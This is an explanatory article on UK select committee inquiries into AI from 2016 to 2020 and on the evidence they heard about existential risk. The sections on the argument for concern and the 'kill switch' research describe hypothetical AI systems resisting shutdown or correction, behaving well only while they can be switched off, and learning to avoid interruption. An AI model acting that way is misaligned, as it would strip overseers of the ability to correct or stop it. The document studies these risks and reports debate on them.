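# UK parliamentary inquiries into artificial intelligence, 2016–2020, and the evidence they heard on existential risk

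## Select committees and the debate about AI risk in 2016

Three committees of the UK Parliament published reports on artificial intelligence (AI) between 2016 and 2020. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in 2016. A House of Lords committee appointed to study AI followed with *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. In December 2020, the Lords Liaison Committee's *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* reviewed what the government had done since the 2018 report. The committees spent most of their time on issues such as jobs, skills, research funding and the ethics of systems already in use. But researchers also told the first two committees that very capable AI might one day escape human control, or even threaten humanity's survival, and parliamentary procedure partly determined what came of that warning.

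### How an inquiry works

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers (members of the House of Lords) that takes evidence on a subject and publishes a report with recommendations. According to *Select committees*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a think tank, only backbenchers (members without a government job) can serve. For this reason, Nicola Blackwood stopped chairing the Commons committee in July 2016, in the middle of its AI inquiry, when she became a health minister. At the time of the report, the committee's ten members were five Conservatives, four Labour MPs and one from the Scottish National Party.

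An inquiry usually opens with terms of reference, which list the questions the committee wants answered. In March 2016 the Commons committee asked about four topics: the effect of robotics and AI on jobs and skills, whether the UK was exploiting the economic and social opportunities, research funding, and "the social, legal and ethical issues" that the technology raised. Long-term risk was not on the list. Anyone who wanted to discuss it had to raise it under the last heading, which was broad enough to include it.

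A committee publishes its terms of reference with a call for written evidence, and anyone may reply. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) is later than these inquiries but describes the usual routine. Members read the submissions, use them to prepare questions, and decide whom to invite to a public hearing. They may invite someone because a submission interested them or because the evidence has a gap, and some witnesses have sent nothing in writing. The Commons committee received 67 submissions on AI and heard 12 witnesses, so it never questioned most of the people who wrote to it. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) limited each submission to six sides of A4, which left little room for an unfamiliar argument with several steps.

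After the hearings, the members agree a report. The Institute for Government notes that Commons chairs typically want every member to endorse it, because a unanimous report is more likely to win support across the parties. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings* sets a stricter rule for Lords committees. The chair presents a draft, the majority settles the text, and members who disagree may move amendments but may not publish a minority report. Both practices seem likely to favour statements that a mixed group of politicians can easily accept. A danger that is decades away, and on which the expert witnesses disagree, is harder to include in such a report, whether or not the danger is real.

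Under the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), the guidance for civil servants in force in 2016, government departments should aim to respond to a committee's report within two months. They may take longer over a complex report if they tell the committee why, but should take more than six months only in exceptional cases. The reply is normally a Command Paper, a formal document that ministers present to Parliament, although a letter is enough for smaller matters. A reply that introduces new policy will probably need the agreement of ministers across government.

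Ministers must respond to a committee's recommendations, but the committee cannot make them act. They can reject a recommendation, or accept it and then do little. Even so, researchers supported by the Nuffield Foundation, who studied the work of seven Commons committees from 1997 to 2010, found that the government accepted around 40% of their recommendations. Of those that called for a significant change of policy, about a third succeeded. The researchers also found that committees had influence beyond their recommendations, for instance by drawing evidence together or bringing an issue to ministers' attention.

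The government must reply to a select committee's report, which in practice means replying to its recommendations. Ministers don't have to respond to the evidence witnesses give, even if the committee publishes it in full. Whether the government had to address the concerns researchers raised about existential risk therefore depended largely on whether a committee turned them into a recommendation.

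### Three kinds of committee

The Commons Science and Technology Committee lasted for the whole of a parliament and chose its own subjects. It was responsible for examining the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. It could return to a subject if it was dissatisfied with the government's reply.

The Lords committee of 2017–18 was a special inquiry committee, then called an "ad hoc" committee, which studies one subject and is dissolved once it has reported. According to Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025), the Lords have normally appointed at least one each session since 1993, and raised the number to four after a review in 2013. The House appointed the AI committee on 29 June 2017 and set a reporting deadline of 31 March 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence appointed by House of Lords* (2017). It asked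 the committee to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI. Like the Commons inquiry's remit, this was broad enough to include extinction but did not mention it.

When Lord McFall, who chaired the Lords Liaison Committee, put reforms to the House, he said one of the two main criticisms of the system was that a special inquiry committee dissolves once it reports and so cannot follow up with the government (Hansard, *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2019). The Liaison Committee is mostly an administrative body, which divides resources among the other Lords committees and recommends subjects for special inquiries. Under the reform, the chair of a former special inquiry committee could ask it to reopen the matter. If it agreed, it would bring in that chair and three former members, hold a few hearings and publish a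 short report, to which the government had to respond. The AI follow-up of 2020 was the first use of this procedure, according to the Lords notice reposted as Wired-Gov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020). Its purpose was to check progress on the recommendations of 2018, so a subject that had produced no recommendation then had no natural place in it.

### The argument for concern

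All AI in 2016 was narrow, meaning that each system did one task or a few related ones, such as filtering spam or recognising speech. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at almost all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far outperform people. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted in its report that nobody had yet built general AI, and that people disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible.

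An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's account of its own research in the field, uses the slightly broader wording "human extinction or civilisational collapse", which would include a collapse from which people later recovered. Neither definition would cover mass unemployment or most wars.

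Alignment means making an AI system act in line with human interests and intentions. It overlaps with two older engineering terms. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification is what people want. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that a system could pass the first check and fail the second.

With these terms the basic argument fits into four steps.

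1. People may build an AI system that is more capable than they are.
2. The goals that the system pursues may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. Such a system may resist when people try to correct it or switch it off.
4. Since it is more capable than they are, its resistance may succeed, and people may never regain control.

The idea that machines might overtake people is as old as computer science. Alan Turing hoped in 1950 that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and in a lecture the next year he said that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Later writers added that AI research is itself an intellectual task, so a system that was good at it could help design its own successor, and machines might then quickly pull ahead of people.

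An AI system could have the wrong goals mainly because it is hard to write down what people want. A computer works towards the objective its designers specified, or towards whatever its training rewarded, and both can leave out things that everyone took for granted. A sufficiently intelligent machine might well understand what its makers had meant and still not act on it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee better goals.

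A machine could resist being switched off without having a will to live. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so if it can reason about its situation, it has a reason to prevent that. A machine with nearly any other goal would have the same reason, and would also have a reason to resist nearly any attempt to replace its goal. People could also lose control without any resistance from the machine. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 distinguishes "active" loss of control, where a system undermines its overseers, from "passive" loss of control, where people hand over decisions that have become too fast or too opaque for them to supervise.

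Each of the four steps in the argument is only a possibility, and a sceptic can reject any of them. Some sceptics thought that AGI was impossible or centuries away. Others expected engineers to find and fix faulty goals by testing, as they do other faults. The most common objection was that people could always switch the system off. Bostrom replied that a system clever enough to foresee this might behave well for as long as it could be switched off, in which case good behaviour in tests would prove less than it seemed to. That is a strong reply to anyone who treats the off switch as a complete solution, but it does not show that such a system is likely. The argument as a whole establishes that the risk is possible, but the size of the risk depends on probabilities that nobody in 2016 had a good way of measuring. The argument also doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so someone who thinks it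 is fifty years off can accept all four steps and disagree with those who are alarmed only about how soon to start work.

### The institutes in Oxford and Cambridge

Three university institutes did much of the British work on this argument, and all three later gave evidence to Parliament.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, at first for three years. Anders Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history of the institute in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is not unbiased. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and it worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject around 2011, and FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its staff also saw reaching policymakers as part of their job, so a call for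 evidence from Parliament was the sort of opportunity they wanted.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012. CSER covered environmental and biological dangers as well as AI. Rees was also a member of the House of Lords. The newest centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was also at Cambridge. The Leverhulme Trust announced a £10 million grant for it in December 2015, and it opened in October 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It studied only AI, and covered near-term effects as much as distant ones.

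The three organisations were small and had people in common. Price helped found CSER and then became the Leverhulme Centre's academic director, and FHI and CSER ran joint projects. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

### The public debate, 2014–2016

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) became a bestseller and brought the argument to a wide readership. According to Sandberg, it began in 2009 as one chapter of a book on existential risk in general and grew until it replaced that book. Also in 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a short article with Russell, warning that to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The warning carried weight because Hawking was the most famous scientist in Britain and Russell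 was the co-author of the standard textbook on AI. That October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Newspapers repeated the phrase for years. It probably did the researchers' case some harm, because it suggested an evil machine when they were worried about a competent one with the wrong objective.

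Many people in the field were unconvinced. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. CSER evidently invited speakers who disagreed with it. That June it hosted a lecture by Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, on whether human-level AI was looming or illusory. She described what existing systems could do as "specialised tricks".

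In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by the London-based AI company Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go is a board game with far more possible moves than chess, and researchers had widely regarded it as an unsolved "grand challenge". People already worried about AI saw the match as a sign that progress could outrun expectations. But DeepMind told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that AlphaGo could not "for the moment" do anything except play Go. The match put AI on the front pages, but a win by such a narrow system settled very little about AGI.

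The Commons committee launched its inquiry the same month. By its own account, it did so because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when the committee asked for one, rather than because of AlphaGo.

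## What researchers told the Commons committee about long-term risk, 2016

The committee had asked the government for a statement as part of its "evidence check" work, but the government failed to produce one. The inquiry therefore began with doubt about whether there was a reasoned AI policy to examine. Long-term risk fitted only under the last of the inquiry's four terms of reference, which covered social, legal and ethical issues. Most of the 67 submissions came from companies, universities, professional bodies and public agencies that focused on other issues.

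The 12 witnesses appeared at two hearings, on 24 May and 28 June 2016. Only one of them, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI, worked at an institute that studied existential risk.

### The risk researchers' written evidence

Huw Price wrote only about the long term in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which he submitted in a personal capacity in April 2016. He coordinated it with a submission from Simon Beard of CSER on the uncertainty in estimating long-term risks.

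Price started with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park and often talked with him about machine intelligence. In 1965 Good tried to put an economic value on an "ultraintelligent" machine. He noted an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times that, or one "mega-Keynes". But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the huge effect might be a bad one. In Price's view, people knew little more than this fifty years later, but the incentive had changed. Each step towards more capable AI now had obvious commercial value, as well as value for national security, so companies and governments would keep taking those steps by default.

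(Price also wrote that AI was already worth trillions of dollars and "well on the way" to a mega-Keynes. On Good's numbers it was nowhere near. A million times £100 billion is £100,000 trillion, so a few trillion falls short by a factor of tens of thousands. The argument survives this, because it needs only strong incentives.)

Price wrote that the date of AGI was hard to predict, partly because it might depend on an unknown number of further conceptual advances. He noted that a leading AI researcher had recently called it "decades away" to calm people, but Price saw that as a reason to start preparing. He warned the committee against leaving the subject to another decade or generation because it seemed too hard, too much like science fiction, or less pressing than other questions about AI. Witnesses at the first hearing, a month later, gave the last two of these reasons.

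FHI and CSER sent a joint submission with the Global Priorities Project, a small policy research group with close ties to FHI, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter on AI research priorities in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico. Many AI professionals signed the letter, and Price cited it as a sign of growing interest in the subject. The four organisations told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the best use of Britain's expertise would be a "Warnock-Style" commission, which is discussed at the end of this section. According to the Oxford Martin School (2016), of which FHI was part, FHI also recommended in its evidence that the government take a broad and global view of AI, and proposed regulatory bodies in both industry and government to make sure that development was safe and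 responsible.

The committee also used an example from a second submission, which the Global Priorities Project sent on its own. In one game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the program made a move so unusual that the commentators assumed it had malfunctioned, and it went on to win. AlphaGo could not explain the move. That hardly matters in a board game, but it illustrates a problem that came up repeatedly at the hearing. When a capable system does something strange, people can't easily tell whether it is a mistake or a good idea they haven't understood.

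Two submissions that might have dwelt on superintelligence seem to have focused on other subjects. Google DeepMind, whose founders explicitly aimed to build general AI, told the committee about its ethics board and about what AI in autonomous weapons might mean for global stability. The other submission came from Transpolitica, a think tank with links to the Transhumanist Party UK, which favours using technology to extend human abilities. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), was expressly limited to narrow AI, on the ground that this was what companies were then deploying. It discussed a basic income, a reformed school curriculum and the 15 million jobs that automation might affect. The committee later used Karran's description of AI, as statistical tools and algorithms specialised in a single task, for its own working definition.

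### The computer scientists' reply

Two professional bodies, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), made the most direct challenge to the risk researchers in a joint response. AAAI, founded in 1979, was the largest AI society in the world, with over 3,000 members. UKCRC was a panel of leading British computer scientists. The two bodies consulted UKCRC's membership and a selection of AAAI's members before sending their response.

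One of its headings was "The dangers of AI being too dumb rather than too smart". The two bodies wrote that any danger to humanity from superintelligent AI was "certainly a long way off", if it existed at all, because such AI was many decades away. As evidence, they said that computer hardware had improved exponentially over the previous fifty years but machine intelligence had not. They warned instead that people would watch a narrow system like AlphaGo do something brilliant, assume that it understood far more than it did, and then trust other systems too much.

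The point about hardware is a good answer to anyone who predicts the date of superintelligence by extrapolating computing speed, but a weaker one to Price, who had said that progress would depend on an unknown number of conceptual advances. Fifty years of slow progress doesn't rule out a quick advance once somebody has the right idea, though it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects one.

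Elsewhere in the same response, the sceptics, AAAI and UKCRC, came close to the views they disputed. They described the formal verification of robots and AI as "still very much in its infancy", and wrote that systems which adapt, plan and learn would need new methods. Very few existing systems, even impressive ones, could explain their reasoning or recognise their own limits, they said. Giving any system complete autonomy in a critical setting would carry "great risk" unless it had verifiable performance and a robust built-in system of ethical values. They saw many arguments for banning fully autonomous weapons and other safety-critical systems not under human control.

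The two camps disagreed about how soon very capable AI would arrive and whether it was worth discussing in 2016, but they agreed that no one knew how to check a machine that learns. Others with no stake in the argument told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee the same thing. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, wrote that "no clear paths exist" for verifying and validating autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. David Lane, a roboticist at Heriot-Watt University, wrote that traditional methods of software verification could not extend to such systems.

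### The "Terminator" question

The first hearing opened with a panel of four senior figures from British robotics, AI and research funding. Nick Jennings came from a Royal Society working group on machine learning and had recently been a government chief scientific adviser. Stephen Muggleton represented AAAI. Philip Nelson chaired Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for public research funders, and Rob Buckingham ran RACE, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre.

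Nicola Blackwood, in the chair, began with Elon Musk's remark about summoning the demon, contrasted it with the view that general AI was still decades away, and asked Jennings how far AI had actually progressed (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). He said that narrow AI was already in everyone's phone, while general AI of the kind seen in films was "an extremely long way away".

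Jim Dowd, a Labour member, was the first to ask about control. He asked whether the public might fear that "we are creating an entity" which people could not control. Nelson called such fears understandable and said that engineers could answer them by proving that the technology worked. He gave the example of driverless cars in California, which he said had fewer accidents than ordinary cars. Dowd then asked how anyone could make sure that a system which learns was learning what its makers intended. Muggleton said that engineers needed tests that could find exactly where a system had failed, so that they could retrain it. Jennings said that with enough investment engineers could prove important things about static software, but that doing so for systems that adapt was something "we do not really know how to do in its general form". Nelson agreed that this was a fundamental problem.

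A few questions later Graham Stringer, also Labour, half apologised and asked what he called the "Terminator" question. In that film, a weapons system named Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on the people who built it. Stringer asked whether the panel saw any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control in that way, and if not, why not.

Buckingham, who spoke first, said it would be unwise to assume that life would not change a great deal over a very long time. But he worried that people who were "drawn too much down the sci-fi route" would miss the important thing, the effect on jobs and growth now, and he thought "Terminator" was a very long way off. Muggleton agreed, and Buckingham added that they all did. Jennings went further, saying that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime" because the leap from current methods was too hard and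 nobody knew how to make it.

Stringer asked whether it might still happen in the more distant future, and Nelson said that the future was notoriously difficult to predict. When Stringer asked if that meant he was not ruling it out, Nelson replied that the pressing issue was to use the technology well and regulate it properly, and that "if we do that, those scenarios are headed off right away".

Stringer had asked why not, but the panel mostly talked about timing. Jennings's forecast covered about sixty years, since someone aged 25 in the committee room that day could expect to live into the 2070s. He based it on the fact that researchers did not yet know how to do it, which is decent evidence about the next five or ten years but much weaker evidence about the 2060s. Buckingham's answer was about priorities. He would have been right about how the committee should divide its time if the distant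 problem could safely wait, but whether it could was in dispute.

Only Nelson's answer would still apply if the others had the dates wrong. But it depended on proper regulation. Regulation of this sort requires being able to check what a system will do, and he and Jennings had just told Dowd that nobody knew how to do that in general for learning systems. No member pointed this out. A few minutes later Matt Warman, a Conservative, said "Setting aside the Skynet problem" and moved on to employment.

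The film was probably an unhelpful example, because the argument that worried researchers at Oxford and Cambridge does not require a machine to become self-aware or hostile, as Skynet does. A witness can honestly call Skynet far-fetched without having considered a competent system with a badly chosen objective. Dowd got closer to that problem near the end of the session, when he asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, with an absolute ban on harming people ranked above everything else. Buckingham correctly observed that Asimov's stories are about how the laws break down. Nelson referred Dowd to five principles that one of the research councils had published in their place, but was reluctant to recite them from memory. Blackwood then thanked the panel and asked to draw the committee "back from the apocalyptic abyss".

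### Expert forecasts of human-level AI

Cotton-Barratt appeared on the second panel. The other witness was Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns against weapons that cause unacceptable harm, and much of the questioning was about autonomous weapons. Blackwood said that some of the earlier questions had been "earthbound" and others had not, and asked how close general-purpose machines were.

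Cotton-Barratt told the committee that it was extremely hard to be confident about when human-level AI would arrive. But several surveys of people who work on AI had produced surprisingly similar answers. The average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. Cotton-Barratt cautioned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists about it, but he thought they knew the technology better than outsiders did and that the committee should take their judgement seriously.

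Cotton-Barratt named none of the surveys. The most likely source is a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Price had cited it in his submission for the finding that most of the AI researchers who replied thought AGI more likely than not well within this century. If so, Cotton-Barratt was reporting research co-written by the founder of his own institute. A member who knew this might have asked who had answered the survey and how they were chosen, though the connection doesn't make the figures wrong.

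Researchers answering these surveys gave the year by which they thought the chance of human-level AI would reach one in two, so a respondent who said 2045 also saw an even chance that it would take longer. The "average" summarises those years, and if it is a median, half the respondents gave a later date. An average of 2045 can include individual answers ranging from the next decade to never. Nobody in 2016 had a record of successful long-range AI forecasts to check the experts against, so close agreement between surveys showed that the field's opinion was stable, but not whether it was right.

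The committee heard two very different forecasts in one sitting. Jennings said that nobody present would live to be troubled by machines out of control, because the technology was so hard to build. Cotton-Barratt said that the typical expert gave even odds of human-level AI within about thirty-five years. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since human-level AI might arrive and cause no trouble, but they imply very different views of how hard it is to build. The members could have asked why the two differed, but did not. Blackwood repeated the 10% figure to Moyes, without Cotton-Barratt's "may be", and Moyes said that he had no idea about general AI because it was not his area of expertise.

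### Cotton-Barratt's advice

Stephen Hawking had called AI potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Cotton-Barratt told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it could also be "somewhere in the middle", and did not argue that catastrophe was likely. He said that something that might transform society deserved attention even if it was decades off, and that people could use the time to look for ways to make good outcomes more likely. He thought Britain led the world in this work, and knew of no academic centres for it outside the network around Oxford and Cambridge.

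Blackwood then asked what legislators should be doing about it now. The witness replied that it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions, and that "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". But they were about to write rules for driverless cars and other near-term systems, and he said such rules tend to last. He therefore advised them to ask whether each new rule would still be sound if the systems became radically more capable. The advice was modest and would have taken little effort to follow, but it was hard to turn into a recommendation because it described a way of drafting every rule rather than a specific action for a minister to take.

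Stringer returned to verification, asking how anyone could check that a system which learns and plans was still doing what its makers intended. Cotton-Barratt wanted more research on this. He said people understood the algorithm by which AlphaGo had learned, but not how it thought about Go. He described transparency as a matter of both who could understand a system, whether its programmers, its users or the general public, and in how much detail. Better tools for improving either, he said, would justify more confidence in advanced systems.

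When Stringer asked whether opaque machines would be limited in practice, for instance in surgery, Cotton-Barratt answered "It could", which Stringer called a political answer. Cotton-Barratt then said that if the statistics showed an opaque automated system was safer than no automation, some people would accept the trade, and "we should perhaps be unhappy" that they did. He seems to have meant that a society could come to rely on systems it did not understand through a series of choices that each looked sensible.

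Blackwood asked whether there was so little research on verifying advanced systems because it was too early or because too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt said it was mostly because too few people were doing it. He conceded that it would be too early for almost any other technology, since safety research gets easier as a technology gets closer and researchers can work on things that exist. He said AI was an exception "only because of the potentially extreme transformational nature of this technology".

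His argument was more careful than the one his critics usually answered. He granted that early research is inefficient but held that the stakes made it worth doing. Rejecting this would require showing that the stakes were lower than he thought, or that research done so far ahead would be useless rather than just inefficient, and neither Jennings nor the AAAI response had tried to show either.

It was an MP, the Conservative Chris Green, who brought up alignment by name. He said that in years to come people would want "a value alignment" between systems and their moral codes, and asked how anyone would design it. Many of those concerned about the long term were working on exactly that question, Cotton-Barratt replied. Once systems became too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they did, people would still need the systems' actions to fit human interests. Researchers were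 at the stage of breaking the problem into smaller ones and writing research agendas. In his final answer he came back to how hard it would be:

- alignment might turn out to be easy, or it might turn out to be hard;
- reasonable people held both views;
- the government should not simply assume that it would be easy.

He suggested that the government support academic research on the subject, or perhaps carry out studies of its own.

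Nobody at the hearing used the word "extinction". No member asked why a machine might have the wrong goals or whether it might resist being switched off, and Cotton-Barratt did not volunteer an explanation. The members therefore heard that the outcome might be very bad and that researchers were working on alignment, but little about how misalignment might lead to that outcome. A listener who knew only "Terminator" would have had to rely on the film for an explanation. Cotton-Barratt may have judged that a calm witness would do more good than an alarming one, which would have been reasonable after the first panel. But it meant that the sceptics' case was put more strongly than his. Blackwood closed by saying that the public misunderstood a lot about AI, partly because of films, and asked what could be done to prepare society.

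The second hearing seems to have moved further from long-term risk, based on who was invited. The June transcript in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists submissions from Rose Luckin, who studied technology in education, and from Deloitte, Innovate UK, Microsoft and the robot maker ABB. But Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, added to the evidence on verification. He said researchers had concentrated on getting slightly better results on well-defined problems and had treated the interpretation of their algorithms as secondary. They were not yet where they wanted to be in making algorithms "completely verifiable and validated", he said, though he thought things were improving.

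### The proposal for a commission

The most concrete request from FHI, CSER and their partners was for a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a government committee on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the early 1980s, and its work led to a law and a permanent regulator. British politicians generally admired this precedent, in which a small expert body took on a subject that frightened people and produced rules that lasted.

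The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee credited the Warnock proposal to a joint submission, but noted that Future Advocacy, a think tank, had made the same point. Geoff Mulgan, the chief executive of the innovation foundation Nesta, had called for something similar in February 2016. He wanted a "Machine Intelligence Commission" with powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which the government had disbanded. He complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

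At the hearing, Jennings, the witness most certain that general AI was remote, called Warnock's inquiry and the regulator that followed it a good model. He contrasted them with the handling of genetically modified crops, where he said engagement with the public had not come early enough. Although general AI was for the distant future, he said, engagement "needs to start now". This made the commission unusually easy to agree on, because it could attract both people who feared losing control of AI and people who feared that the public would turn against a useful technology. But they wanted it for different purposes, and a commission set up to reassure the public would not necessarily spend any time on alignment.

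Warnock's committee was also a weaker precedent than it seemed. Doctors were already delivering IVF babies when it sat, so its members could examine a real procedure and decide what to allow. An AI commission could do the same for driverless cars, but not for AGI, which did not yet exist. Warnock's committee also dissolved when its work was done, and a regulator followed. Price thought a single decisive intervention would be impractical for AI because the field would keep changing: "we are bound to be scanning a moving horizon". He asked instead for a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, which would bring together technologists, academics and policymakers and advise on the long-term future of AI. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term from the start, because he thought short-term concerns would otherwise always push long-term ones aside. Placing the body under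 the adviser was shrewd, because the adviser heads the Government Office for Science, which the Commons committee existed to scrutinise.

Near the end of the hearing, Cotton-Barratt had a chance to argue for a commission in person. Warman pointed out that the government was going to set up a council for data science ethics, and asked whether AI needed one too. Cotton-Barratt said that data science and current AI used largely the same algorithms, so data ethics "may be about the right level of foundation for it now", though the question might need another look in a few years if AI became more sophisticated. He did not mention the commission that FHI had proposed in its joint written submission. The two positions are compatible if the council was to deal with the use of data and the commission with larger questions, but he did not say so, and an MP who had not read the joint submission would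 have thought that FHI was content with the council. In a separate written submission, he recommended a broad "community of interest" to work on how to govern AI, which would include social scientists, ethicists, AI researchers, industry and government ministries.

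## What the Commons report concluded, and how the government replied

The committee published its 99-paragraph report on 12 October 2016, with only four recommendations. In two of them, it called on ministers to publish their overdue Digital Strategy and to set up a leadership council for robotics. The other two concerned the remit and membership of a new Commission on Artificial Intelligence. None mentioned loss of control or a threat to humanity, though the commission's remit was broad enough to cover both.

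### Jobs, ethics and robotics

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began with jobs, and the evidence it heard conflicted. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, and the Bank of England had put the number at up to 15 million. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte told the committee that Frey and Osborne had considered only what was technically possible, not cost or political resistance. Other witnesses expected new jobs to replace the old ones. The committee concluded that nobody could yet foresee the outcome and that the country should prepare to retrain people throughout their working lives. Its members were annoyed that the Digital Strategy, due in January 2016, had still not appeared. They also noted that the government was closing the UK Commission for Employment and Skills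 and had shown no sign of engaging with the scenarios for a more automated labour market that the commission had published in 2014.

The chapter on ethics and law was mostly about systems that were in use or close to it. Its examples included Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and Google DeepMind's work with NHS hospitals, where journalists were asking whether patients had agreed to share their records. Lawyers did not know who would be liable when a driverless car crashed. The committee set out the campaigners' and the government's cases on autonomous weapons but made no recommendation, just as it described long-term risk without taking a position.

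The last chapter, on research and funding, was the most critical of ministers. In 2013 the government had named robotics as one of "Eight Great Technologies" in which Britain would lead the world. In March 2015 Greg Clark, then the science minister, agreed to set up a leadership council for robotics and told officials to go ahead, but the council was not set up. Rob Buckingham, who had helped write the strategy that proposed the council, blamed a change of government and "a slight change of direction". When the committee asked for an explanation, the government replied that "things have moved on since then". Funding was also a concern, because an official advisory council had calculated in 2015 that 80% of the money for British robotics research came from the European Union, which Britain had voted to leave in June 2016. The committee wanted the leadership council set up without delay, along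 with a national strategy backed by government money.

### Where the evidence on long-term risk went

The report discusses general AI only in paragraph 6. The committee noted the disagreement about whether and when anyone would build it, then quoted the 2014 warning by Stephen Hawking and his co-authors against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The next paragraph moves on to the difference between robots and AI, and the committee never explained what worried the scientists or why dismissing the idea would be a mistake.

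Huw Price's submission was entirely about the long term. The committee cited it once, in a footnote to the same paragraph, to support the statement that general AI did not yet exist. It listed Simon Beard's submission on the uncertainty of long-term risks among the evidence received but did not cite it.

The word "existential" occurs five times in the report, always as part of the name of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk:

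- two footnotes give the centre as the venue of Margaret Boden's lecture, which the committee cited for the limits of existing AI;
- paragraph 65 names the centre as an example of British leadership;
- a footnote to that paragraph credits the joint submission that proposed a Warnock-style commission;
- the list of written evidence includes the same submission.

The words "extinction" and "alignment" do not appear in the report. "Superintelligent" appears once, in a footnote that gives the title of the article by Hawking and his colleagues. Another footnote cites an article in *The Economist*, "Frankenstein's paperclips", for the story about Google's photo app. The paperclips in the title come from a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

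Owen Cotton-Barratt had said that Britain led the world in thinking about such questions, and in paragraph 65 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited the founding of FHI and CSER as proof. It repeated the point in its conclusions, calling the UK "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI". The committee treated having a centre for the study of existential risk as a credit to Britain, but did not say what an existential risk was or that the centre thought AI might pose one.

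#### Control as a testing problem

Under the heading "Safety and Control", the committee wrote four paragraphs on verification and validation. It began by saying AI should operate as intended, without "unwanted, or unpredictable, behaviours", and concluded that developers needed methods to verify that a system was functioning correctly. It then quoted several witnesses on how hard this was for systems that keep learning once in use.

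This was a fair account of what most of the engineers had said, but the committee treated a disagreement about goals as a problem of testing. The risk researchers feared that a system might fail to meet its specification, and also that the specification itself might be wrong. "Operating as intended" could cover both problems, but the committee discussed only the first.

It came closest to the second in paragraph 42, which mentions two pieces of research from June 2016. One was reported in the press as a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with academics at Oxford. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind had written the paper with Stuart Armstrong, who worked at FHI, though the committee did not say so. Orseau and Armstrong considered a machine that learns from rewards and sometimes has to be interrupted by people. If each interruption reduces its reward, the machine may learn to avoid being interrupted.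 They showed that some learning algorithms do not have this problem and that others can be altered to remove it. The committee quoted a description of the aim, which was to let people interrupt a system repeatedly without its learning "how to avoid or manipulate these interventions". Resistance to being switched off is the third step of the argument for concern, and the paper put it in a form that engineers could study in 2016. But the committee did not explain why a machine might learn to resist, and it presented the work as a sign of progress.

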